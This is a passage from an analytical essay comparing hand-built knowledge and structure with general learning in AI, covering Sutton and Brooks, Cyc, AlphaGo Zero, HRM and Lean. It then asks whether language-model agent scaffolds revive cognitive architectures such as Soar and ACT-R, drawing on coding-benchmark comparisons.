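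Sutton's cases come from chess, Go, speech and vision. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on deep search and special hardware. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned from self-play. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did more computation. Vision researchers once programmed systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks replaced those methods. Sutton concluded that people should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

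Chess is a less clear-cut example, because Deep Blue combined massive search with a good deal of human chess knowledge. Its engineers worked with grandmasters to hand-tune how the program evaluated positions.

Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* that human design had moved into the structure of the network rather than disappeared. His main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image so that it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Suppose a layer turns an image of 100 by 100 pixels into another grid of the same size. If every output had a separate weight for every pixel, the layer would need 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights, whereas a single 3-by-3 filter needs nine. Brooks thought it would be absurd to use enormous amounts of computation to make a network learn from data that an object's position doesn't change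 what it is.

He also pointed out that the networks lacked people's ability to see a stop sign as red in almost any light. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph sign. He argued that collecting and labelling enough pictures to fix this would build in human knowledge just as much as programming a colour-processing stage would.

Brooks was right that human work moved from writing rules to designing network structure, and Sutton had already mentioned convolution as one of the few things modern vision networks build in. They disagree mainly about whether all human ingenuity counts equally. How often people can reuse it matters. One convolutional design works for cats, house numbers and handwriting, while a rule that stop signs are red helps only with stop signs, so designing structure instead of rules reduces the work people have to do.

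Brooks also wanted to count the total cost, including energy and computers that only large companies could afford. He called this way of making progress unsustainable. The cost has grown, but companies have kept paying it, and their spending has produced the frontier systems of 2026.

### Human text as built-in knowledge

Sutton does not see language models as a clear victory for his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Such a system would act, see what happened and adjust, so it could keep gathering data after human text ran out.

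Patel suggested that this kind of learning could start from a language model, and mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge didn't have to hurt, but in practice it always had, because researchers get locked into that approach. He also thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

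Language models are consistent with Sutton's advice at the first level, because nobody writes their facts by hand, but at the level of data they depend almost completely on people. AI systems proved new theorems in late 2026, which shows that starting from human data can lead well beyond imitation. These results do not refute Sutton, since he had treated mathematics as a separate case.

### Cyc and the cost of writing down common sense

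Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer the knowledge that people assume everyone has. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat". Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc uses such statements. Suppose a woman sees her daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the woman is smiling. Cyc assumes that she is not and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is one's child, people love their children, and a first step is an accomplishment. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the woman is smiling, and it can list every rule it used.

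Nearly all these rules have exceptions. If each rule holds 95 per cent of the time, and the exceptions are independent, an argument that needs ten rules is sound about 60 per cent of the time, and one that needs 100 is sound less than 1 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of 100 steps. They acknowledge that long chains can go wrong, and Cyc weighs arguments for and against a conclusion to limit such errors.

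Speed was the other difficulty. Lenat's team wanted a formal language that could express anything English can, but no general method could reason in it fast enough. So they added special-purpose reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admits that the general theorem prover, kept as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row before the team turned it off, which made Cyc slightly faster.

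When Cyc was too slow at a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided the slow reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner. More applications therefore meant more hand work, which is nearly the reverse of what Sutton recommends. Some of that work did cover many cases at once. Recording separately that each pair of 10,000 kinds of living thing is distinct, such as moose and mouse, would take about 100 million statements. Cyc's builders instead linked it to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups are separate unless one contains the other. However, biologists had already done most of the organising, and everyday life has no such classification.

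An essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts Cyc's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is 15,000 assertions per person-year, or about 60 per working day, including the time spent on software. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start to learn by reading once it had enough knowledge. Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed.

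Outsiders rarely tested Cyc, but one test in the early 2000s came close to isolating the value of its stored knowledge. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The systems then took an exam of 100 new questions, which people had translated into formal language. Cyc's team could draw on thousands of existing concepts, while the company Ontoprise started from nothing. A third team, led by the research institute SRI, had a library of general concepts and the help of four chemists.

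All three did about as well as an average student, but Cyc scored slightly lower than the other two. It got about 50 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, against about 70 per cent for each of the others, partly because it sometimes gave more than one answer. It also surprised the organisers by doing worse than SRI's system on the free-form questions, some of which needed common sense. Three systems and one exam are not much evidence, but Cyc's general knowledge did not give it the advantage that Lenat's theory implied.

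### What AlphaGo Zero kept and dropped

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero separates two human contributions, knowledge of how to play Go well and a method for looking ahead. According to DeepMind (2017), the program skipped the usual first stage of learning from human games and instead played only against itself, starting with random moves.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training loop. For each position, a neural network gives every move a probability, together called **p**, and estimates the result as *v*. A tree search then simulates 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising, and returns better probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the result *z* is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training reduces the error

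*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. The second measures how far the network's move probabilities were from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the search changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The second term is then 1.00, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The improved network guides the next search, which then finds better moves.

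Silver and colleagues measured several design choices in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games:

| Comparison | Level of design | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Search, against the same network without it | Control loop | 2,130 |
| Residual network, with shortcuts between layers, against a plain convolutional one | Network structure | Over 600 |
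| One network for moves and results, against two | Network structure | About 600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, against AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-made features | Data and knowledge | 327 |

The last comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two programs may have differed in other ways, but AlphaGo Zero also won their match by 89 games to 11. Another test used the same network design for two players, training one on expert games and the other through self-play. The player trained on expert games was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-play player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

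So human Go strategy hurt performance in the long run, while the human-designed search added more than anything else in the table. The figure of 2,130 understates the contribution of search, because the network tested without search had learned from searches during training. The result fits Sutton's view, since search is one of his two general methods, but the search is still an explicit control loop that people wrote rather than one the network discovered.

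AlphaGo Zero also needed the exact rules of Go. In its first three-day run it played 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. At about 200 moves per game, that is more than 1.5 trillion simulated continuations, all correct because the rules have no exceptions. A household robot has no comparable simulator, so this method does not transfer easily to the situations Lenat wrote his rules for.

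### How much a brain-inspired hierarchy added

In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It has a slow module that plans and a fast module that handles details, an arrangement based on the different speeds at which the brain processes information. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

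ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 per cent on puzzles that Sapient had not seen, which is impressive for such a small network. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2 per cent. ARC Prize then changed one part at a time on the public puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
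| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes over the answer instead of one | Roughly doubles |
| Train on the 400 target puzzles' examples, without 560 other puzzles | Down from 41 to 31 per cent |
| Use 300 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each puzzle, not 1,000 | Little change |

Most of HRM's gain came from the outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for revision, rather than from the hierarchy for which it was named and publicized. Even its 5-point advantage over the transformer may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation and ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings. Revision mattered most in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were tested with only one pass.

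Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one unknown cell. Its design relies on the model keeping the right answer once it reaches it, but they showed that further steps can change that answer. They also found that the answer does not improve steadily from step to step, which fits poorly with the idea of a planner directing a worker.

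The AGI projects of the 2000s mostly lacked this kind of test. HRM is good evidence for a loop that lets a network correct itself, which is a simpler piece of explicit design than the brain's hierarchy. Without the test, HRM would look like good evidence for copying that hierarchy.

### Learned proofs and explicit checkers

The best recent case for explicit rules comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small core program, the kernel, tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel doesn't choose which step to try next. Making that choice was the hardest problem for PLN and NARS, whose designers had to invent attention and priority systems for it. A trained model now solves this problem by proposing the proof.

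A checker makes even an unreliable generator useful. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct proof in 300 attempts. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the correct proofs among hundreds of wrong ones.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of results from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean checking preventing such errors, but if errors were equally likely in all the papers, all three would fall outside the Lean group about one time in six.

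In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere can be smoothly transformed into one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof does not cover that result.

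On their blog, Xena, mathematicians who use Lean recommend some further tests for AI-written code. One reason is that a kernel checks whether a proof fits its statement, but not whether the statement means what people think. If somebody defined a prime as any whole number above 1 that is divisible by itself, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is prime. People still have to get the definitions right, and mathematicians have spent years writing a shared library of them, mathlib, largely by hand.

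This looks a lot like the cognitive synergy that Goertzel wanted, since a learner and a logical system together do what neither does well alone. It also shows that hand-written knowledge can be useful. But mathlib's definitions have no exceptions, and every later proof can reuse them. A proof kernel also can't verify everyday claims, such as that a mother is smiling.

### Few examples, continual learning and inspectable reasoning

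People who favour explicit design also claim that explicitly designed systems learn from fewer examples. Vicarious made this claim for its CAPTCHA reader, but about a year later an ordinary network beat the reader using the same training images. HRM, a more recent case, learned from about 1,000 puzzles without earlier training on text, but an ordinary transformer did nearly as well in the same setup. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code that must have appeared in training, so it cannot infer a new puzzle's rule from examples given only after training.

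In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, the top entry scored 24.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle. A study of tiny networks that reason recursively won first prize for papers, which again suggests that repeated refinement helps. These results suggest that small systems can learn a lot from little data with the right training procedure, but they give no special support to hand-written facts or separate cognitive modules.

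The case for continual learning is stronger. HTM and Monty kept learning without losing much of what they knew, at least in their developers' tests. Patel and Sutton agree that all mammals can do this and that language models cannot. Patel adds that a language model can abandon a wrong approach partway through a problem and try another, but doing so does not change its weights. The new brain-inspired companies have plans for continual learning but have not yet published results.

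The need for continual learning is a reason to change the learning algorithm, or perhaps the network structure, but not to build in explicit knowledge. Sutton, the best-known opponent of building in knowledge, wants continual learning as much as Hawkins does.

The clearest advantage of explicit systems is that people can inspect their reasoning. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) notes that a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit, and calls for a new shared store of explicit knowledge. Cyc can show each rule behind a conclusion and where the rule came from. Lenat and Marcus therefore propose that each kind of system check the other. Cyc would flag a language model's conclusion as suspicious if no logical argument supported it, and the language model would flag Cyc's if nothing in human writing resembled it.

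In the chemistry exam, the graders seldom found mistakes in Cyc's explanations, but they complained that trivial steps buried the important chemistry. Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. A complete record lets an expert audit an answer, but does not make the audit quick. Lean avoids this problem because a machine does the checking, but outside mathematics and software, people rarely have a specification exact enough for a machine to check against.

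### How far the failures support a general rule

None of OpenCog, NARS, LIDA, MC-AIXI-CTW, HTM and RCN reached the frontier, but six failures prove little. If each project had an independent one-in-five chance of success, all six would still fail about 26 per cent of the time. Only OpenCog, NARS and LIDA relied mainly on explicit knowledge or separate modules, and at the same odds all three would fail about half the time.

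Sutton's historical cases add some evidence, because in each one many researchers worked on the same task and their results could be compared. But he chose cases that fit his lesson, and in all of them programs could be scored clearly, so the cases are weaker evidence about work where success is hard to define.

The controlled comparisons support designing a component by hand when people can reuse it across many problems and it becomes more useful as computation grows. Tree search, convolution, a loop for revising answers and a proof checker all meet these conditions. Cyc's everyday rules mostly do not, because each new subject needed more rules and each rule had exceptions. By this standard, OpenCog's attention system and LIDA's cycle were reasonable to design by hand, since they were meant to work for any subject. Their developers may have erred in relying on people for so much of the knowledge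 that these mechanisms would handle.

The format of knowledge is the level with the least evidence, although Goertzel and Wang both cared a great deal about it. None of these experiments compared storing knowledge as a graph of explicit statements with storing it as learned numbers while keeping the data, computation and control loop the same.

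## Whether language-model agents revive cognitive architectures

A language-model agent's scaffold may include a store of past experience, a planner and a library of skills. Soar, ACT-R and LIDA had similar parts, at least in their designs, long before language models could act as agents. The similarity alone doesn't show that these architectures influenced today's agents or that the parts are useful. Engineers may have arrived at them independently, and better models may soon not need them.

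### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop rejects every order dated 29 February, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

The scaffold first assembles the context, the text that the model will read, which contains standing instructions, the owner's request and a list of tools. Soar's working memory does the same job, holding current perceptions, goals and intermediate results. A context differs from the equivalent parts of older architectures in format and size. It is mostly plain text and can now run to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas ACT-R has a few typed buffers, for the goal, a retrieved memory, perception and movement, and LIDA makes contents compete for a limited workspace.

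Next, the scaffold searches notes from earlier sessions and finds a note that the shop stores dates in London time. Soar would keep such a fact in semantic memory and a record of a past event in episodic memory. In ACT-R, each memory has an activation that changes with use and determines the chance of retrieving the memory and how long retrieval takes. A simple agent ranks its notes by their similarity to the request, so a note that has helped 50 times has no advantage over one that has never helped.

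The model then writes a plan and picks an action. In Soar, if-then rules propose actions, called operators, and other rules set preferences among them. A language model usually produces one action directly, without listing the alternatives.

Language-model agents most resemble the older architectures when they call a tool, in this example to open the file that reads dates. Those architectures also send commands to the outside world and take in the results as perceptions.

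Finally, the agent corrects the file, runs the tests and stores a note about what it learned. Soar can store facts and episodes too, but its most distinctive kind of learning produces a new rule.

### Impasses and chunking in Soar

A Soar agent with the same job might have rules that propose two operators, editing the date reader and editing the calendar table, but no preference between them. This tie is one kind of impasse. Others occur when preferences conflict or when Soar has no operator to choose.

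Soar responds by creating a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to break the tie. The agent might trace a rejected order there and find that the date reader fails before the program looks at the calendar table. The substate then passes the original problem a preference for editing the date reader, which resolves the impasse.

Chunking then compiles the facts that the result depended on into a rule: if an order fails on its date and the error comes from the date reader, prefer editing the date reader. The rule leaves out the customer's name because the result did not depend on it. The next time the rule's conditions hold, it applies at once and no impasse occurs.

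A language-model agent that reflects on a failure and writes itself a note does only part of this. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, point out that such notes often lack the conditions needed to reuse them safely. A badly judged recovery can also change the agent's state before the diagnosis has been checked. Saving a copy of the state regularly helps with the second problem, but the agent still has to identify the type of failure and learn a rule from it.

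### The 2023 framework

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, by Sumers, Yao and colleagues at Princeton (2023), is the best-known attempt to connect language-model agents with cognitive architectures. It starts from production systems, the sets of if-then rules inside architectures such as Soar. Each rule, or production, turns one string or state into another. A language model takes a prompt *X*, assigns a probability to each possible continuation *Y*, and produces *X* followed by *Y*. The paper therefore treats the model as a probabilistic production system, with billions of unreadable parameters in place of readable rules.

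Soar needed a procedure to decide which production, or if-then rule, to apply. "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" suggests that similar procedures can turn a language model into an agent. The model also removes two weaknesses that had made cognitive architectures less popular in AI. Soar's designers had to write many rules in advance, and the rules worked only in settings that people could describe in logic. A language model acquires its "rules" from internet text and accepts almost any input that someone can put into words.

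The framework, CoALA for short, has four kinds of memory:

| Memory | What it holds | In the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information for the current decision | The request, the open file, the latest error |
| Episodic | Past experience | A record of last month's repair |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and the agent | "The shop stores dates in London time" |
| Procedural | How to do things | The model's weights and the agent's code |

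An agent can act on the outside world, which CoALA calls grounding, or on its own memory. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning changes working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

Existing agents fit this scheme in different ways. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scored each of 551 fixed skills on how useful it seemed and whether the robot could perform it at that moment. ReAct generated text reasoning before each action and had no long-term memory to write to. Tree of Thoughts proposed several partial solutions, evaluated them and searched among them.

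The good fit is not very surprising, because CoALA is broad enough to describe almost any program that stores information and acts in a loop, and most of these agents predate it. Its advice is more specific, and somewhat at odds with the idea of rebuilding a whole mind around the model. Sumers and colleagues recommend using code sparingly, for general algorithms such as tree search that make up for a model's weaknesses. They also note that a more complex decision procedure can suit a particular problem better but works on fewer problems.

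### What memory and planning added in 2023

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Park and colleagues, describes 25 characters living in a small simulated town, each controlled by an early version of ChatGPT. The scaffold records everything a character observes and retrieves memories by a weighted sum of three scores:

score = *a*·recency + *b*·importance + *c*·relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5 per cent for every game hour since it was last retrieved, to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, then adds them. The recency score works a little like ACT-R's activation, because each retrieval refreshes the memory, but unlike activation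 it doesn't affect how long retrieval takes.

The characters also wrote plans, and reflections that drew general conclusions from their memories. Park and colleagues interviewed characters with some of these parts switched off, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. A system similar to chess ratings turned the rankings into scores:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
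| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

If the rating system had its usual settings, the full architecture would win about 69 per cent of comparisons with the version that lacked only reflection, and 93 per cent with the version that lacked everything. Memory of events made the biggest difference, which was almost inevitable because some questions were about the character's own past, such as who was running for mayor. The test measured how believable the agents were, which does not show that they were competent.

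*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a more practical test, in which an agent played the game Minecraft. The agent combined GPT-4 with an automatic curriculum that proposed the next task and a library of programs that had worked before. A loop ran each new program and returned any errors, and a second copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the rival agents. Wang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Putting the tasks in random order cut the number of items found by 93 per cent, and removing the self-check cut it by 73 per cent. Without the library, progress tended to level off later in the run. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

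Voyager's skill library, which most resembles Soar's procedural memory, mainly saved time. In a new world, Voyager took an average of 18 rounds to make a compass with the library and 26 without it, and succeeded in all three attempts either way. A diamond pickaxe took an average of 19 rounds with the library and 36 without it, and one of the three attempts without the library failed.

These ablations show that structure mattered a lot with the models of 2023. But the most valuable parts, the curriculum and the self-check, were GPT-4 itself with different instructions, rather than separate algorithms like those in OpenCog. A better model would therefore improve both parts, or might do both jobs without separate prompts.

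### Inheritance or convergence?

In July 2026 Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, with eight general platforms for running agents and 42 specialised systems. One system, AIOS, counts in both modern groups. They asked of each mechanism what information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether it learns from the result. They then gave each resemblance two codes. The first records the evidence for where it came from:

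- **E1:** the modern developers name the older architecture as a source of the mechanism.
- **E2:** the modern system has similar stored information and a similar control structure.
- **E3:** it solves the same problem with a different internal organisation.
- **E4:** its parts connect in a similar way, with no evidence that anyone passed the idea on.

The second code records how fully the modern system implements the mechanism:

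- **D0:** only the name or general idea is similar.
- **D1:** the software has a function with a similar role.
- **D2:** it has explicit stored information and components for the mechanism.
- **D3:** a trigger makes the mechanism act without further instruction.
- **D4:** experience changes how the mechanism works in future.

PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and looks up a recovery for each. Fan and Lan compare this with Soar's impasses and code it E3 and D3. Both systems respond automatically to the same problem, but unlike Soar, PALADIN has no protected substate and doesn't compile the solution into a rule.

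Fan and Lan's detailed list contains 19 correspondences. Thirteen are E3, four are E2, and only one has documented lineage. That one concerns systems that combine a language model with the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which an agent keeps an intention until it has a reason to reconsider. Fan and Lan conclude that modern developers often arrived at these mechanisms independently. The implementations are substantial, since nine of the 19 reach D4. However, a missing citation is weak evidence against influence, because ideas such as working memory have been common knowledge in psychology and AI for decades.

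According to Fan and Lan, modern systems have many of the old parts but lack five of the couplings between them:

- **Memory:** no system links a memory's activation, its retrieval time and its usefulness for action in one rule, as ACT-R does.
- **Failure:** no system combines Soar's whole sequence of a typed impasse, a protected substate, a returned result and a compiled rule.
- **Attention:** some systems have a global workspace like LIDA's, but do not learn from the outcome of each broadcast what to admit next time.
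- **Commitment:** no general mechanism keeps an agent to its goal until a stated condition releases it, while letting it change methods on the way.
- **Uncertainty:** no single estimate of uncertainty follows a decision through planning, tool use and stopping, and determines how much checking it gets.

They had a sixth candidate, managing learned skills, but dropped it when they found that a system called GraSP already did all of it. This is a good sign for the method because it shows that their claims that something is missing can be proven wrong.

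Nobody has shown that the five couplings would improve a modern agent, and Fan and Lan present them as hypotheses. No independent second rater checked their coding, and they call the codes provisional. The boundaries between some codes are unclear even within the review. Its explanation of the scale uses the comparison of AIOS with EPIC, an older architecture, as the example of E4, but its results code the same comparison as E3. This discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that documented lineage is rare, because neither code implies documented lineage.

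### Simple and elaborate scaffolds on the same model

Coding benchmarks give the most evidence on how much the scaffold matters. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix 500 real problems in Python projects and checks the repairs with hidden tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for the same models in different scaffolds:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
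|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

GPT-4o did best in Agentless, which makes the model find the fault, repair it and check the repair in a fixed order. With Claude Opus 4.5, the simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, did nearly as well as far more elaborate ones. Its roughly 100 lines of Python leave most decisions to the model, and it scored 76.8 per cent, against 77.6 for OpenHands, which adds features such as file editing and web browsing.

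A better model in the same simple scaffold made a much larger difference. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6 per cent. These figures come from many sources with different settings, and people tried fewer scaffolds with the later models, which tends to narrow the gap between scaffolds. Still, the trend fits the view that scaffolds mostly make up for weak models.

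A more controlled comparison points the same way. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models on 642 harder coding tasks in three scaffolds. In mini-SWE-agent the models could only type commands, while Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing files. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
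| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between runs. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, was also the most sensitive to the scaffold, but the extra tools can't be the whole reason, since its best and worst scaffolds both had them. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

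The simple scaffold also did well in two smaller comparisons. *CodeClash* (2025), in which models write programs that compete against each other, compared mini-SWE-agent with the fuller SWE-agent. The best rank was the same in four of six cases and within two places in the others. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), mini-SWE-agent scored 89 per cent to OpenCode's 81 on SWE-bench Verified, but 76 to OpenCode's 79 on SWE-bench Pro. Its accuracy fell less than OpenCode's on both benchmarks when the experimenters rewrote the code without changing what it did.

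In other tests, the choice of scaffold made a large difference. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's small o4-mini model solved 27 of 50 coding problems in SWE-agent but only three in a general-purpose scaffold. Strong models' scores also vary widely on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 59.4 and 80.2 per cent there, depending on the scaffold. Of the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, 14 had scores that varied by 10 points or more.

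Some of these gaps may reflect extra computation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 per cent in a scaffold that fed it a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt and 62.9 per cent in one that used 79,000. Chance also plays a part, since five runs of a single scaffold would together solve more problems than the best run alone. This could explain some of the difference in *ReCreate* (2026), which reports that five scaffolds running GPT-4o together solved 184 of 300 problems, while the best solved 147, and treats the difference as room for better scaffolds.

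These results don't fairly test Soar's or LIDA's mechanisms, because the scaffolds differ mainly in their tools, instructions and error handling. Benchmark scores also combine the effect of a scaffold with those of the model's ability and incidental settings, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes. The results do show that an agent can be very good at repairing software with hardly any cognitive architecture outside the model.

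### What training has absorbed

Models now do several jobs that the scaffold used to do. ReAct needed a special prompt to make a model reason before it acted, and in 2023 Sumers and colleagues expected uses like this to change how developers train models. By 2026, extended reasoning was a standard setting on many of the models in these comparisons.

Much of the planning has also moved into the model, since mini-SWE-agent has no separate planner. Models seem to need fewer special tools, too. In *CodeClash*, they were free to install any software, but none did.

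Checking is a less certain case. Voyager needed a second copy of GPT-4 to verify its work, while the models studied by Dan and colleagues could decide when to run a test. Runs with a test after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, but this may be because better runs are more likely to reach that stage. In an experiment cited in *Inside the Scaffold*, using prompts to add or remove agent-written tests changed the results by at most 2.6 percentage points.

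Longer contexts have partly replaced retrieval. Smallville's characters needed a retrieval formula partly because their memories did not fit in the model's context. The three models in the October 2026 comparison had contexts of a million tokens, enough to hold a long working session.

Training for a scaffold can have narrow effects. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested how well models fine-tuned for the SWE-agent scaffold write single functions. They beat the original model inside the scaffold, but the 32-billion-parameter model did not beat it outside. That model scored 66.6 without the scaffold, 39.6 inside it with a limit of ten steps, and 63.5 with a limit of 75. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 without the scaffold and 24.5 with it.

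Lasting memory is the clearest example of a function still handled outside the model, because anything a model learns in one session must be saved in an external store to be available in a later one. Permissions, spending limits and the sandboxes where agents run code also remain outside. There is good reason to keep them there however capable the model becomes, because a limit that the model enforces on itself is weaker.

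### Revival, convergence or temporary support

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) makes the most direct case for a revival. It argues that older models already divide many problems into ordered steps, and that a language model can carry out each step in far more settings than the original programs could. People can also follow such a design more easily. Sumers and colleagues hold a milder version of this view.

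Fan and Lan think present-day agents mostly converged on designs similar to the old architectures and generally were not developed from them. They still consider the old architectures worth reading as a source of precise mechanisms to test.

The remaining view is that scaffolds are temporary supports for weak models. This follows naturally from Sutton's argument that general methods overtake built-in structure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, comes close to this view by suggesting that extra complexity brings diminishing returns. However, it presents this as an intuition about a fixed model, which does not imply that better models need less scaffolding. In 2023, Park and colleagues instead predicted that memory, planning and reflection would remain as language models improved. So far they seem right about memory and less right about planning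 as a separate module.

Researchers on cognitive architectures have stricter standards for what would count as a revival. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that John Laird, who leads Soar, requires an architecture to develop over time and to use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks. He excludes toolkits for building agents. By this standard, which predates language-model agents, a scaffold alone would not qualify. A model and scaffold together would meet the requirement for new tasks but would have more trouble meeting the one for development. Ron Sun, who created the CLARION architecture, wants an architecture to model the processes of the human mind, which few builders of coding agents try to do.

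Some of these researchers have added a language model to their own architecture but left the architecture in control. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), Soar is the core of a robot's control system, and the language model translates between English and Soar's symbols. NARS-GPT and Hyperon's wrapped neural networks use a similar design. By 2025 the Soar project had done little to integrate Soar with language models, so its work cannot yet show which arrangement works better.

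Current coding benchmarks cannot show which of these positions is right, because every task starts afresh, and Dan and colleagues allowed only 50 minutes for each. A better test would give agents a job lasting months, such as maintaining one large program, where a mistake made in the second week can recur in the twentieth. Each new model would do the job twice with the same number of tokens, first with a plain scaffold and a file of notes, then with a recovery module added. If the module's advantage shrank towards zero with each new model, it would have been a temporary support, whereas a lasting advantage would mean that the structure itself matters.

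To tell revival from convergence, experimenters would need to compare two recovery modules, one that follows Soar's full sequence from impasse to compiled rule and one that engineers designed without it, such as PALADIN's. If the agent using Soar's sequence repeated fewer of its old mistakes, Soar would contain something that modern engineers had not found. If both agents did equally well, convergence would be the better description.
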